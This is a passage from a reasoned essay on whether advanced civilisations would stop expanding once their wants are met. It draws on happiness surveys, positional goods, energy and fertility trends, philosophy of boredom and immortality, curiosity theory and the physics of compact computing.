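Few of these surveys reached the very rich. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note that several standard surveys put all incomes above a cutoff, between $110,000 and $150,000, into a single group. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, therefore compared 33,269 people with a wide range of incomes with two wealthy samples from earlier research, 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money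 buy happiness for millionaires*. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes.

A logarithmic curve would produce the same ratio as the last comparison, so the ratio doesn't show that money matters more at the top. Suppose a low income is about $22,000 and a middle one $75,000, a little less than two doublings apart. Three times as many doublings above the middle income would reach between $2 million and $3 million a year, which is plausible for people this rich. Killingsworth also warns that the study doesn't prove money causes the difference, and nobody had asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment.

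### What the surveys leave open

In these surveys, every doubling of income brings the same gain in happiness, so people have not reached satiation. But the pattern can't continue for ever. A gain of five points between $15,000 and $250,000 is about 1.2 points per doubling. The Sun's output is about 44 doublings above humanity's present energy use. If happiness followed resources at the same rate over that range, the median person would gain more than 50 points. But that person already scores above the midpoint of the 100-point scale, so a gain that large would exceed the maximum. At some point happiness would have to level off, or people would have to change what they mean by "very good", but we can't work out where from surveys that go no higher than today's billionaires.

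The surveys measure how people feel, while the premise that wants level off is about what they would try to get. A contented astronomer may still want a larger telescope, and someone who would be happier with a larger income may not think it worth the effort. Working hours are a closer measure of what people try to get, although employers have a large influence on them.

The best support for satiation in these studies comes from the reasons income and happiness go together. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives could statistically account for 74 per cent of the association between income and momentary happiness, and trouble paying regular bills could account for 38 per cent (the two overlap). In a state of material abundance nobody would struggle with bills, and people might gain control over their lives without using more energy. Everyone could then have much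 of the benefit of being rich, and further wealth might not add to it. But happier people may feel more in control and also earn more, in which case removing money worries would change less than these percentages suggest.

### Contests for rank

Growth can't satisfy Keynes's relative needs for everyone at once. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things whose worth depends on having more or better ones than other people.

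Suppose ten families want the only house with a view of the sea. The richest family would pay up to $1 million and the next richest up to $900,000, so the richest gets the house for a little over $900,000. If every family's income doubles, all ten can eat better and travel further, but their ranking by income stays the same and their bids for the house double. The same family gets the house at twice the price, and the other nine still have no view.

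Other contests use up whatever the contestants put into them. Suppose two people compete for a title, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. A standard result in the economics of contests is that each will spend a quarter of what the title is worth to them. If both have an income of 100 and would give up 20 for the title, each spends 5 and has an even chance. If they value resources logarithmically and their incomes double, each would give up 40 and spends 10, so the contest uses up twice as much while their chances stay even.

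Material abundance could make the contest for rank more intense, because someone who has almost everything else loses little by spending more on it. If the value they get from ordinary consumption follows the first bounded curve of the previous section, R/(R + k), the amount they would give up for a small, fixed advantage in rank grows roughly with the square of their resources. Each doubling of wealth then roughly quadruples what they are willing to spend, until the contest takes a large part of everything they have.

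How much people care about rank is harder to establish. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute and relative income are both associated with weaker negative emotions, but that only higher relative income is associated with stronger positive ones. The turning points are also higher in richer regions, which suggests that people compare themselves with those around them. But Stevenson and Wolfers found that people in rich countries are much more satisfied than people in poor ones, which would not be the case if only rank within one's own country mattered. People evidently want both comfort and rank, and only their desire for comfort might level off through growth alone.

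A contest for rank need not consume physical resources, though. Bidding for the house only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Chess players compete for titles mainly with talent and time. Abundance might even push contests in this direction, because a large house no longer sets anyone apart when everybody can have one. People who wanted to stand out would turn to things that stay scarce, such as original works of art, rare skills or other people's admiration.

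But a contest can be entirely digital and still use a great deal of energy. Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve a numerical puzzle, and each miner's chance of earning new coins depends on its share of the network's total computing power. The system makes the puzzle harder as more computing power joins, so extra effort doesn't increase the supply of coins. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) reports that the network grew from about 7 million calculations a second in 2009 to 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> in 2024. Computers became vastly more efficient over those years, and miners used the improvement to do more calculations because each had to keep up with the others.

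People might also measure rank by resources, so that the owner of two stars stands above the owner of one. Competition for rank could then absorb any amount of resources. Keynes hoped that a rich society would see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness and would honour people who knew how to enjoy life. Customs do change in this way, and a civilisation that admired poets more than owners would have less reason to expand. But abundance would end acquisition only if every group able to expand shared those tastes.

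### Energy use per person

Energy records measure what people have used, rather than how they feel about it. Gurovich uses world energy totals from 1965 to 2024. Dividing them by United Nations population estimates separates the two factors in total demand, population and energy use per person.

| | 1965 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 4.95 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts | 20.16 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts | 4.1 times |
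| Population | 3.3 billion | 8.2 billion | 2.4 times |
| Energy use per person | 1,500 watts | 2,500 watts | 1.7 times |

Total energy use doubled about twice. Population growth accounted for about 1.3 of those doublings, and greater use per person for the other 0.7. With a constant population, energy use would have grown by just under 0.9 per cent a year instead of more than 2 per cent.

If ten billion people kept raising their energy use at that slower rate of 0.86 per cent a year, they would still need the Sun's whole output in about 3,500 years. An end to population growth would therefore delay a civilisation's need for other stars by only a couple of thousand years.

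Energy use per person has already stopped growing in some rich countries. In the United States, Corbet's example, it has fallen since 1979 while output per person has roughly doubled. Americans bought far more goods and services but needed less energy for each, because machines improved, services took a larger share of spending and some factories moved abroad.

Gurovich argues from world energy totals that civilisations are unlikely ever to use the whole output of a star. The paper's subtitle describes the result as a "falsification of exponential energy growth", but Gurovich tested only the rate of 1 per cent a year that Kardashev assumed in 1964. The data rule out that rate because real growth was about twice as fast. In a statistical comparison, an exponential curve that grows by 2 per cent a year fits the sixty annual figures as well as a straight line does.

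Extended from 2024 to 2100, the straight line gives about 39 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts and the exponential gives about 93 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The exponential would reach the Sun's output around the year 3550, while the straight line would take 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Mullan and Haqq-Misra show that an S-shaped curve also fits their historical data adequately. It levels off at about three times today's use, a ceiling they chose arbitrarily for illustration. Past totals alone can't show whether growth will continue, slow down or stop.

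Gurovich rejects exponential growth as a long-term forecast because the waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. This would limit a civilisation's ability to grow, not its desire to. The limit applies only to energy used on the planet, so it could even give a civilisation a reason to leave. Gurovich accepts that a civilisation that moved beyond its planet might return to exponential growth.

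Slower growth in energy use is weak evidence about what people want. World energy use fell in 2009 because of a financial crisis and in 2020 because of a pandemic, not because people had become content. Growth can also slow because energy becomes expensive, governments restrict its use, equipment improves or fewer children are born. A better test would be to make energy much cheaper for people who already live comfortably and see whether they used more of it. If they did, high prices had been limiting their use, and abundance would remove that limit.

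### Fewer children

The evidence from family size is more favourable to the claim. Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have about 2.2. World Bank estimates for the early 2020s put the average at about 4.5 in low-income countries, 2.5 in lower-middle-income countries and 1.5 in both upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Roughly half of humanity lives in the two richer groups, where the average is below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself without immigration.

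Earlier forecasters did not expect this. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, whose calculations Mullan and Haqq-Misra updated, used a formula that matched population growth from antiquity to the mid-twentieth century. It assumed that the growth rate was itself proportional to the population N:

dN/dt = γ<sub>0</sub>N<sup>2</sup>, which gives N = 1/(γ<sub>0</sub>(T − t)).

Under this formula the population becomes infinite at time T. With 3.7 billion people in 1972 and γ<sub>0</sub> at 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per year, T falls 54 years later, in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. The United Nations now projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly decline.

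Parents had fewer children while the resources to support more were growing, and food shortages did not cause the decline. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that existing cropland could feed about 17 billion people on a vegetarian diet with no waste, and that food production will probably outpace population in all but the most extreme projections. Falling birth rates are the clearest human example of people stopping well short of what their resources would allow, and in most countries nobody had to force them.

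Mullan and Haqq-Misra infer that population pressure may never push humanity to the stars. They also show that settling other worlds could relieve such pressure only for a while. If the population grows at a rate γ and the density of settlement stays the same, the settled volume must grow at that rate too. A sphere of radius r whose edge moves outwards at speed v grows in volume at the rate 3v/r, so the edge has to move faster as the sphere gets larger. It reaches the speed of light, c, when

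r = 3c/γ.

At the 2 per cent growth of the early 1970s, this radius is only 150 light-years. At rates around 1 per cent, it is roughly twice as large, and settlers would reach it in 800 to 1,400 years, after occupying about 100,000 worlds. Beyond that point, they could not find new room as fast as their numbers grew. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that a population that had stopped growing could settle the galaxy at any pace it liked. Low fertility removes one reason to go, but people could still go for others. According to Centauri Dreams' *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (2005), the physicist Claudius Gros observed that advocates of space settlement already rely on intellectual and emotional arguments instead of overpopulation.

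Low fertility would limit a population's size even if people stopped dying. Suppose that ten billion people have yet to have children, that nobody ever dies, and that women have an average of 1.5 children. Each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, so the total approaches 10 billion × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75<sup>2</sup> + …) = 40 billion. With an average of two or more children per woman, the total would grow without limit, so fertility would have to stay below two for as long as the civilisation lasted to keep the population stable.

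It isn't clear that families would stay small in an advanced civilisation. People in rich countries have small families partly because children take up parents' time, interrupt careers and need an expensive education. Machines that cared for children, or longer lives that left time for several families, could remove some of these reasons. Population projections are also very sensitive to small changes in fertility. In those that Mullan and Haqq-Misra review, an extra half a child per mother raises the population in 2100 to almost 17 billion, and constant fertility raises it to about 25 billion. A preference for large families could also spread if children inherit it from their parents.

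### One species over two centuries

All of this evidence comes from one species. Gurovich cautions that sixty years of energy data from one civilisation cannot show how growth rates vary between civilisations. The sixty figures are also not independent, since a year of fast growth tends to follow another. More surveys and longer records would describe humans better but would not solve this problem.

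Human wants also come from a particular evolutionary history. Keynes argued that people's deepest instincts evolved for the struggle to subsist, so he dreaded what leisure would do to them. A species that evolved with little interest in rank might find contentment much easier, while one whose members naturally had hundreds of offspring might find it almost impossible to keep its population stable. Low human fertility and stubborn human ambition could each be unusual, but we know of no other civilisation to compare ours with.

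Even the richest humans have not lived in material abundance as the claim defines it. A billionaire can buy almost any manufactured object, but lives in a society where most people can't. Surveys of the very rich therefore mix the benefits of having plenty with the benefits of having more than others. In a civilisation where everyone was equally rich, only the benefits of plenty would remain, and nobody has yet measured those on their own.

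Even long records can mislead. Keynes estimated that the average person's standard of living in the most developed societies changed little between about 2000 BC and AD 1700, and was at most twice as high in the best periods as in others. Someone extrapolating from that record would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. The two centuries of rapid growth since then are a much shorter record, and Vallstrom estimates that settling the galaxy would take 2,500 times as long.

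## Boredom and the search for novelty

Corbet, who expects advanced civilisations to stay small, thinks their explorers would tire of what their probes found. In a 2016 talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted instead that future AI systems would work as scientists, set their own goals and, out of curiosity, spread through the galaxy within a few million years.

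These predictions rest on two kinds of boredom. People may tire of having more and stop acquiring planets and stars, or they may tire of what they already know and go looking for something else. The same people can feel both, and someone who has seen everything at home still won't travel if they expect the next star to look much like the last. Much therefore depends on where they expect to find the most novelty for their effort. A civilisation able to edit its own minds could also remove boredom altogether.

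### What boredom is for

John Eastwood and other psychologists proposed in 2012 that boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to engage in a satisfying activity but being unable to. By this definition, a bored person still wants something, unlike an apathetic one. Shane Bench and Heather Lench argued in *On the Function of Boredom* (2013) that boredom arises when an activity stops being rewarding, and that it pushes people to find a new goal.

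Boredom can make people choose pain. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues published an experiment in which people sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or give themselves an electric shock. All of them had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

Animals also explore when they have no practical need to. Rhesus monkeys will work at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they can solve it reliably. When Michael Kuba and colleagues dropped clams and plastic toys into octopus tanks, hungry octopuses touched the clams more than well-fed ones did, but both groups explored the toys equally. If curiosity worked this way in an advanced civilisation, its members would stay just as curious after their other wants were satisfied. That would cast doubt on premise 2 of the claim, that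 nothing else gives members a reason to acquire.

The purpose of curiosity is less certain. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues count it among the central puzzles of neuroscience and psychology. Nick Bostrom, quoted on steve.blog (2024), suggests that ancestors who sought out new information and varied challenges gained useful knowledge and skills. But a taste for novelty that evolved this way need not be a taste for more resources. A bored person can read a novel, learn an instrument or change jobs without using much more energy.

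### One immortal life

Philosophers have studied boredom mainly by asking whether anyone could enjoy living for ever. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that nobody could. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which a sixteenth-century court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. More than three hundred years later she has not aged, but she no longer enjoys anything. She refuses another dose and dies.

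Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Conditional desires are for things people want if they are going to stay alive, such as food, shelter and pain relief. Categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or fight for justice, give people a reason to stay alive. Material abundance would satisfy many conditional desires but might leave someone with no categorical ones.

Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, sets out two requirements in Williams's argument. A person has reason to go on living until some future date only if they will still be the same person then, and if that later life offers some hope for the categorical desires they have now. Williams seems to think that remaining the same person involves keeping some of the same categorical desires.

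These requirements create a dilemma for anyone who wants to live forever. If Elina's character stays fixed, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone with that character, and she will lose her desires. If her character keeps changing, she may always find new interests, but eventually the person enjoying them will no longer be her. Either way, she has no reason to want an endless life.

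John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that a fixed character need not run out of interests. Some pleasures lose their appeal once achieved, such as climbing a mountain only to prove that you can, but others are repeatable, including good food, music, sex and meditation. Fischer's condition is that people space these out suitably instead of repeating them mechanically (Against Professional Philosophy, 2020). *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved plain water after drinking it for 62 years.

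The other half of the dilemma is also open to doubt. Mitchell-Yellin observes that people's personalities change a great deal during ordinary lives, yet we don't usually conclude that they have become different people. Williams also set a demanding standard by requiring that boredom be unthinkable in an immortal life. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's reply that nobody asks this of a finite life.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters picture human projects as a library with a fixed number of books. They object that authors would write new novels while an immortal reader worked through the old ones, and new diseases would appear while doctors cured existing ones. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom they quote, replies that later works may be "not new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that the library picture fits fundamental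 truths better, because physicists might one day complete their subject. But they argue that people could still find it interesting to apply what they knew.

Mitchell-Yellin later moved the argument from desires to values. In his view, the greatest threat to a meaningful immortal life is that the things a person values might disappear, and getting too much of what one wants is a lesser danger. Someone who loves a particular forest does not tire of it but may live to see it die. This would give a civilisation a reason to protect what it has, which might require keeping some extra resources in reserve.

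Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. On this view, some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a sensible warning for an individual, but a civilisation of billions would probably include a few such people, and they might be the ones to expand.

### From one life to a civilisation

Williams's dilemma is much weaker for a civilisation whose members are born and die. A civilisation doesn't have to keep one character, because nobody minds if their distant descendants have different interests. Changes of character between generations would renew its interests. Hart made a similar argument when he doubted that contemplation would satisfy every generation on a planet.

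This turnover would continue even if nobody aged. Steven Austad, a longevity researcher whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite, calculated that people immune to ageing and disease would live for an average of 5,775 years before a fatal accident. A population of ten billion would then lose about 1.7 million people a year and need as many newcomers to stay the same size. Settling the galaxy over 500,000 years would span about 87 such lifetimes, so no one would have to stay interested throughout.

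Newcomers would also make it easier for a civilisation to stay at home. Old music and mathematics are new to a child, so the same stock of experiences can serve one generation after another without extra resources. Individuals might do something similar by forgetting. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a proposal that immortal people could "recycle" their categorical desires once they no longer remembered satisfying them.

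A fixed stock of experiences can satisfy people who want something new to them, but not those who want to add to what their whole civilisation knows. Once someone has published a proof of a theorem, for example, nobody else can be the first to prove it. People who want to make discoveries are more likely to need larger instruments, more computing power or distant places to study.

*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a future in which pain has almost vanished but meaning has collapsed. It gives each life there a value of 0.41, compared with 0.58 in a world like today's. The calculation assumes this collapse, so the figures can't show that it would happen. Even if it did, a bored civilisation might keep acquiring resources out of habit or for status.

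### Whether interesting things run out

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which machines have made human effort unnecessary and people can reshape their own nature. He asks whether such a world would run out of interesting things, either over one very long life or across a huge population.

Bostrom expects the interest that each further year adds to a single life to fall quickly. Adults already learn less from new experiences than small children do. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he admits that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one.

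Like Fischer, Bostrom thinks that some pleasures renew themselves. The supply of profound truths that humans can grasp may be limited, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. Art falls between the two. Machines could produce new works faster than anyone could get through them, but Bostrom is unsure whether a person who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If so, he suggests, they could adjust what they find interesting and learn to notice finer differences.

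Bostrom also considers how interesting a period is by some objective standard. He expects this to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade and then fall below even fairly stagnant periods of human history. By then, people or machines may have made the most important discoveries. He compares life afterwards to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing while the rules stay the same.

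He suggests that fulfilment may be "satiable in a way that the value of interestingness is not". If so, people could feel entirely fulfilled and still have a reason to want more. Premise 1, that wants level off, would then hold for fulfilment but not for interestingness.

The review on steve.blog rejects Bostrom's forecast, arguing that each idea recombines earlier ones, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially and nobody will ever finish exploring them. The growth is exponential if combinations can be any size. Forty ideas can form only 780 pairs, but about a trillion different groups. Most of those groups would be arbitrary, however, and the number of good ones may not be vast. People could also explore many combinations at home.

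According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Bostrom extends the question to astronomical population sizes. The answer depends on how different two lives must be for both to count as interesting. Bostrom once thought the Virgo Supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> minds. Varying 127 yes-or-no facts about them would be enough to make each one unique, because 2<sup>127</sup> is about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. But if only a million broad kinds of life seem importantly different, even a population of ten billion would average 10,000 people per kind.

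*god mode is boring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a vast population of identical, mildly pleasant lives repels us mainly because of its monotony, and only secondarily because of its low well-being. If so, another trillion similar lives would add much less value than the first trillion, and people who cared mostly about variety would have less reason to fill the galaxy with people.

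### Interest as progress in compression

A theory of what makes something interesting could help to show whether a civilisation would find exploration worthwhile. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives a mathematical theory based on compression, which means describing data completely in fewer bits (zeros and ones). Physical laws compress data well. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that can replace much of a long record of falling apples.

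Let L(t) be the number of bits that a learner needs to describe some data at time t, given everything it has learned so far. The data's interest to that learner is then

I(t) = −dL/dt,

which is the rate at which the description gets shorter. Schmidhuber identifies beauty with simplicity in the eyes of the observer, so he calls interest the first derivative of beauty. The following figures are invented to show how it works.

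| What the learner observes | Bits needed before study | Bits needed after study | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room that is always dark | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A screen of random noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Records of falling objects | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The dark room is dull because the learner can already predict it perfectly, and the noise is dull because it has no pattern to find. The falling objects are interesting while the learner is working out the law of gravity. If that takes ten days, they provide an average of 60,000 bits of interest a day, and none after that. Schmidhuber's learner also gets bored with patterns when it could find others elsewhere with less effort.

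He developed the idea partly to build curious machines. A machine that seeks out whatever it predicts worst can get stuck watching television static, which never becomes predictable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the "Noisy TV" problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Rewarding the machine for improving its predictions solves the problem, since its predictions of static don't improve.

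On this theory, a civilisation could lose interest in other stars long before visiting them all. The first few planetary systems might greatly improve its understanding of how planets form. After that, most systems would fit what it already knew, apart from details with little pattern, such as the exact positions of craters. Curiosity would then be a reason to run a modest survey with telescopes and a few probes, but not to own the systems surveyed.

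Some discoveries could still justify a long search. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in cases where a new object makes older knowledge easier to describe, or the reverse. Life on another planet might do this for biology by showing which features of life on Earth are necessary and which are accidents, so one inhabited planet could be more interesting than a billion lifeless ones.

Because a curious agent has to decide where to look before it knows what it will find, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider the shortest computer program that reproduces some data within a given number of steps. Raising the limit sometimes allows a shorter program to do this, which they count as a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and experiments on three simple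 computing systems support the result. If ten years without progress halved the chance, a century without progress would cut it to about a thousandth of its original value.

A civilisation that had made no progress in studying its home system for a very long time should expect to learn little more from the same data. It would then have reason to stop studying that system and to look for new data elsewhere. Only repeated disappointments in many different places would suggest that nothing interesting was left to find.

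Schmidhuber bases his prediction that AI systems will fill the galaxy on their pursuit of resources as well as their curiosity. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he points out that most resources lie in space and expects AI systems to go after them. His theory of interest alone gives the prediction much weaker support.

### One discovery per doubling

Suppose that a civilisation makes one new discovery each time it doubles its resources. If it starts with one star and grows to R stars, the number of discoveries is

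D(R) = log<sub>2</sub> R.

Growing from one star to 10<sup>11</sup>, roughly the whole galaxy, would yield about 36 discoveries. The first would take one extra star, and the 36th would take another 34 billion. Expanding to the 10<sup>13</sup> stars of the Virgo Supercluster would add only six or seven more discoveries.

How these falling returns affect the civilisation's behaviour depends on what its members want. If they care about the total number of discoveries, each extra star matters less than the one before, and they could eventually stop because even a little effort or harm per star outweighs the benefit.

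Falling returns increase a civilisation's demand for resources if it wants a steady flow of discoveries. If each discovery requires twice the resources of the one before, making one every thousand years means doubling its resources every thousand years. Starting from one star, it would need about a thousand stars after 10,000 years, a million after 20,000 and most of the galaxy after 36,000. It could not expand that fast, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. At a constant speed of expansion, it would have eight times as many stars each time the elapsed time doubled, enough for three more discoveries. If three came between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the next three would take until the year 4,000. A civilisation that depended on regular discoveries would therefore expand as fast as it could, but its discoveries would still become too rare to prevent boredom.

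Waiting might replace some of this expansion. If discoveries depended on the total energy a civilisation had used, rather than its current power, it could stay around one star and make a discovery each time that total doubled. The Sun will shine steadily for about five billion more years, which would allow about 32 discoveries after the first year. Using the rest of the galaxy could add at most 36 more, so a civilisation that stayed around its star would still make nearly half of the total.

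Real discoveries don't arrive so regularly, and some may need a minimum amount of equipment however long people wait. In its account of Bostrom's solved world, Astral Codex Ten jokes that any science left to do might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* argues more generally that once life has reached the physical limits of what it can do with its matter, the only way to do more is to get more matter. A civilisation that had run out of easy discoveries would therefore have a reason to expand, provided that somebody still wanted the difficult ones.

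### Removing boredom

People could keep themselves interested with games before resorting to editing their minds. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives golf as an example of "artificial purpose". Players choose the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and agree to pursue it only with clubs. People whose machines could do everything for them could still set themselves such challenges. According to Astral Codex Ten, sport would probably not stay exciting if computers could predict every athlete's performance. But predictable results would not spoil a game for someone who simply enjoyed playing it.

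If games were not enough, people able to edit their minds could remove boredom directly. Boredom would then no longer drive them to leave home, but they would also never tire of acquiring, and a collector could still enjoy adding a ten-billionth star. Whether the civilisation expanded would depend on its members' other values.

The steve.blog review objects that such editing will come much too late to help people adjust to the abundance AI may bring, because reverse-engineering the brain is harder than building an AI. That may be true of the coming decades, but even a thousand-year delay would be short compared with the time needed to settle the galaxy.

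If boredom pushes people to seek out new things, as psychologists think, removing it has a drawback. Someone who never tired of one puzzle might never move on to the next, and a civilisation without boredom could overlook dangers as well as opportunities. It might solve this by having machines explore on a schedule, whether or not anyone felt curious. Groups that kept their curiosity might also learn more and outgrow the rest.

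Editing minds to remove boredom would also not satisfy people who wanted more than to feel interested. Astral Codex Ten explains that in Bostrom's utopia everyone could feel that life was rich and meaningful, but some would regard a feeling produced on demand as cheating. People who explore only to escape boredom would find it far easier to edit their minds than to travel to another star, but anyone who wants to know what is there would still have to investigate.

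## Growing more efficient instead of larger

A civilisation with an appetite for novelty, or any other want that keeps growing, need not expand to other stars if it can keep getting more out of the energy and matter it already has. Some writers expect computation to become the main activity of advanced civilisations. Computers can work faster when their parts are close together and need less energy when they are cold. These writers therefore think a mature civilisation would improve its machines at home instead of taking more territory.

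### The compact city-state

Ćirković assumes that an "empire" faces soft limits to growth, which it can get past by using more space. He assumes that the limits on a "city-state" are hard, so it can advance only by making better use of what it already has. He calls optimising in this way, especially optimising computation, an "existential imperative", and adds that the civilisation would impose some of the limits on itself.

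One physical reason to stay compact is that signals can't travel faster than light, so they take longer to cross a larger computer. Light crosses a computer the size of Earth in 0.04 seconds and one as wide as Earth's orbit in 17 minutes. Ćirković also assumes that molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would let a civilisation do so much with local materials that it had no economic need for distant ones. He expects perfectionists to prefer simulated surroundings, which they could reshape without limit, to physical ones.

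He also doubts that expansion is worthwhile, because in his reading of history, colonial empires took more effort than they were worth, most clearly in the cases of Spain and Portugal. But those empires still grew, partly because the people who profited from conquest often didn't pay for it. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, point out that city-states, from ancient Greece to Mayan Mexico, far outnumber the two dozen or so empires in history. Ćirković admits that arguments from human history are his weakest, and this count is misleading because one empire can rule more people than hundreds of cities. The Greek city-states also expanded, founding hundreds of settlements around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, many of which became independent city-states.

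The argument about signal delays has a similar gap, because delays limit the size of one tightly connected computer but not the number of computers. Living cells stay microscopic partly because nutrients spread too slowly through a large cell, yet cells cover the planet. A city-state could likewise found a second city-state around the next star without slowing its own machines.

Whether a civilisation would gain anything by growing more efficient instead of larger depends on what its members value. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. This delay would be crippling if every part had to know what the others were doing, but it would hardly matter if the aim were the happiness of many separate minds.

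### Ever denser computing

The futurist John Smart takes the preference for compactness much further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", meaning ever smaller and denser arrangements of matter and energy. His argument draws on an analogy with biological development, in which identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages of growth. Smart proposes that the universe also combines unpredictable events with a few outcomes, including this move inward, that recur wherever conditions allow.

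Smart's evidence is a trend on Earth, where the most complex activity has moved into smaller places that use energy more intensely. The Sun releases about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a human brain about 14 and a modern processor chip more than 100,000. He extends this trend until a civilisation's machines approach the density of a black hole. He expects black holes to be ideal places to compute. Because time runs more slowly near a black hole than far away, civilisations there could also reach the distant future quickly by their own clocks, and meet when their black holes merged. Smart expects few civilisations to stay in ordinary space, and regards any that do as developmental failures.

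This requires computers that work at densities far beyond those of ordinary matter, and users who can store and retrieve information near or inside a black hole. Nobody knows whether either is possible. The hypothesis also treats a trend on one planet as a law for all civilisations, and a single "failure" with self-replicating probes would be enough to fill a galaxy.

Even if Smart is right about density, a dense civilisation could still want more matter. According to the standard formula for black hole entropy, the information a black hole can hold rises with the square of its mass. Ten black holes, each as massive as the Sun, could together hold ten times as much as one, but if they merged and lost little mass, the resulting black hole could hold almost a hundred times as much. A civilisation that used a black hole as its memory would therefore gain more capacity from each additional unit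 of matter than from the last, and might resemble the single compact object into which Kardashev expected many civilisations to merge.

A compact civilisation might also need to keep taking in matter. The philosopher Clément Vidal has speculated that some pairs of stars, in which a dense object draws matter from its companion, could be living things or machines, which he calls "stellivores". *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2024) estimates that a black hole of this kind uses 2.2 × 10<sup>41</sup> joules a year within a region about as wide as the Sun. At that rate it would use up energy equivalent to the Sun's mass in about 800,000 years, and would then need another star. Ordinary astrophysics explains such pairs well, so they are not evidence of alien technology, but they show that something compact can use far more energy than a civilisation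 living on the light of one star.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

The argument for cold computers comes from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit of information turns two possible states of a memory, 0 or 1, into one known state. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of its disorder, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. If the entropy goes into surroundings at temperature T, the least energy the computer must give off as heat is

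E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Temperatures are in kelvins, which count upwards from absolute zero.

| Temperature of the surroundings | Least energy per erased bit | Most bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K, a warm room | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules | 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 3 K, close to that of deep space | 2.9 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules | 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

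A computer in surroundings a hundred times colder can therefore erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy.

Cooling a computer with a refrigerator doesn't save energy overall. Suppose a computer at 3 K sits in a room at 300 K. Erasing a bit produces 2.9 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules of heat, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 times that much energy to pump the heat into the room. The total is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, the same as a computer at 300 K would use. The surroundings themselves have to be cold, which is why Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move towards the dark outskirts of their galaxies.

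A civilisation also heats its surroundings, and it needs an enormous surface to stay cold at high power because the heat radiated per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of temperature. A sphere that used all the Sun's output and stayed at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To stay at 3 K, it would need a radius of about half a light-year, partly because the surrounding radiation, at 2.7 K, would replace much of the heat it emitted. The colder sphere could erase a hundred times as many bits with the same power, but it would have 300 million times the surface, and a message would take almost a year to cross it. Even if it were a sheet of carbon one atom thick, it would have the mass of 34 Earths.

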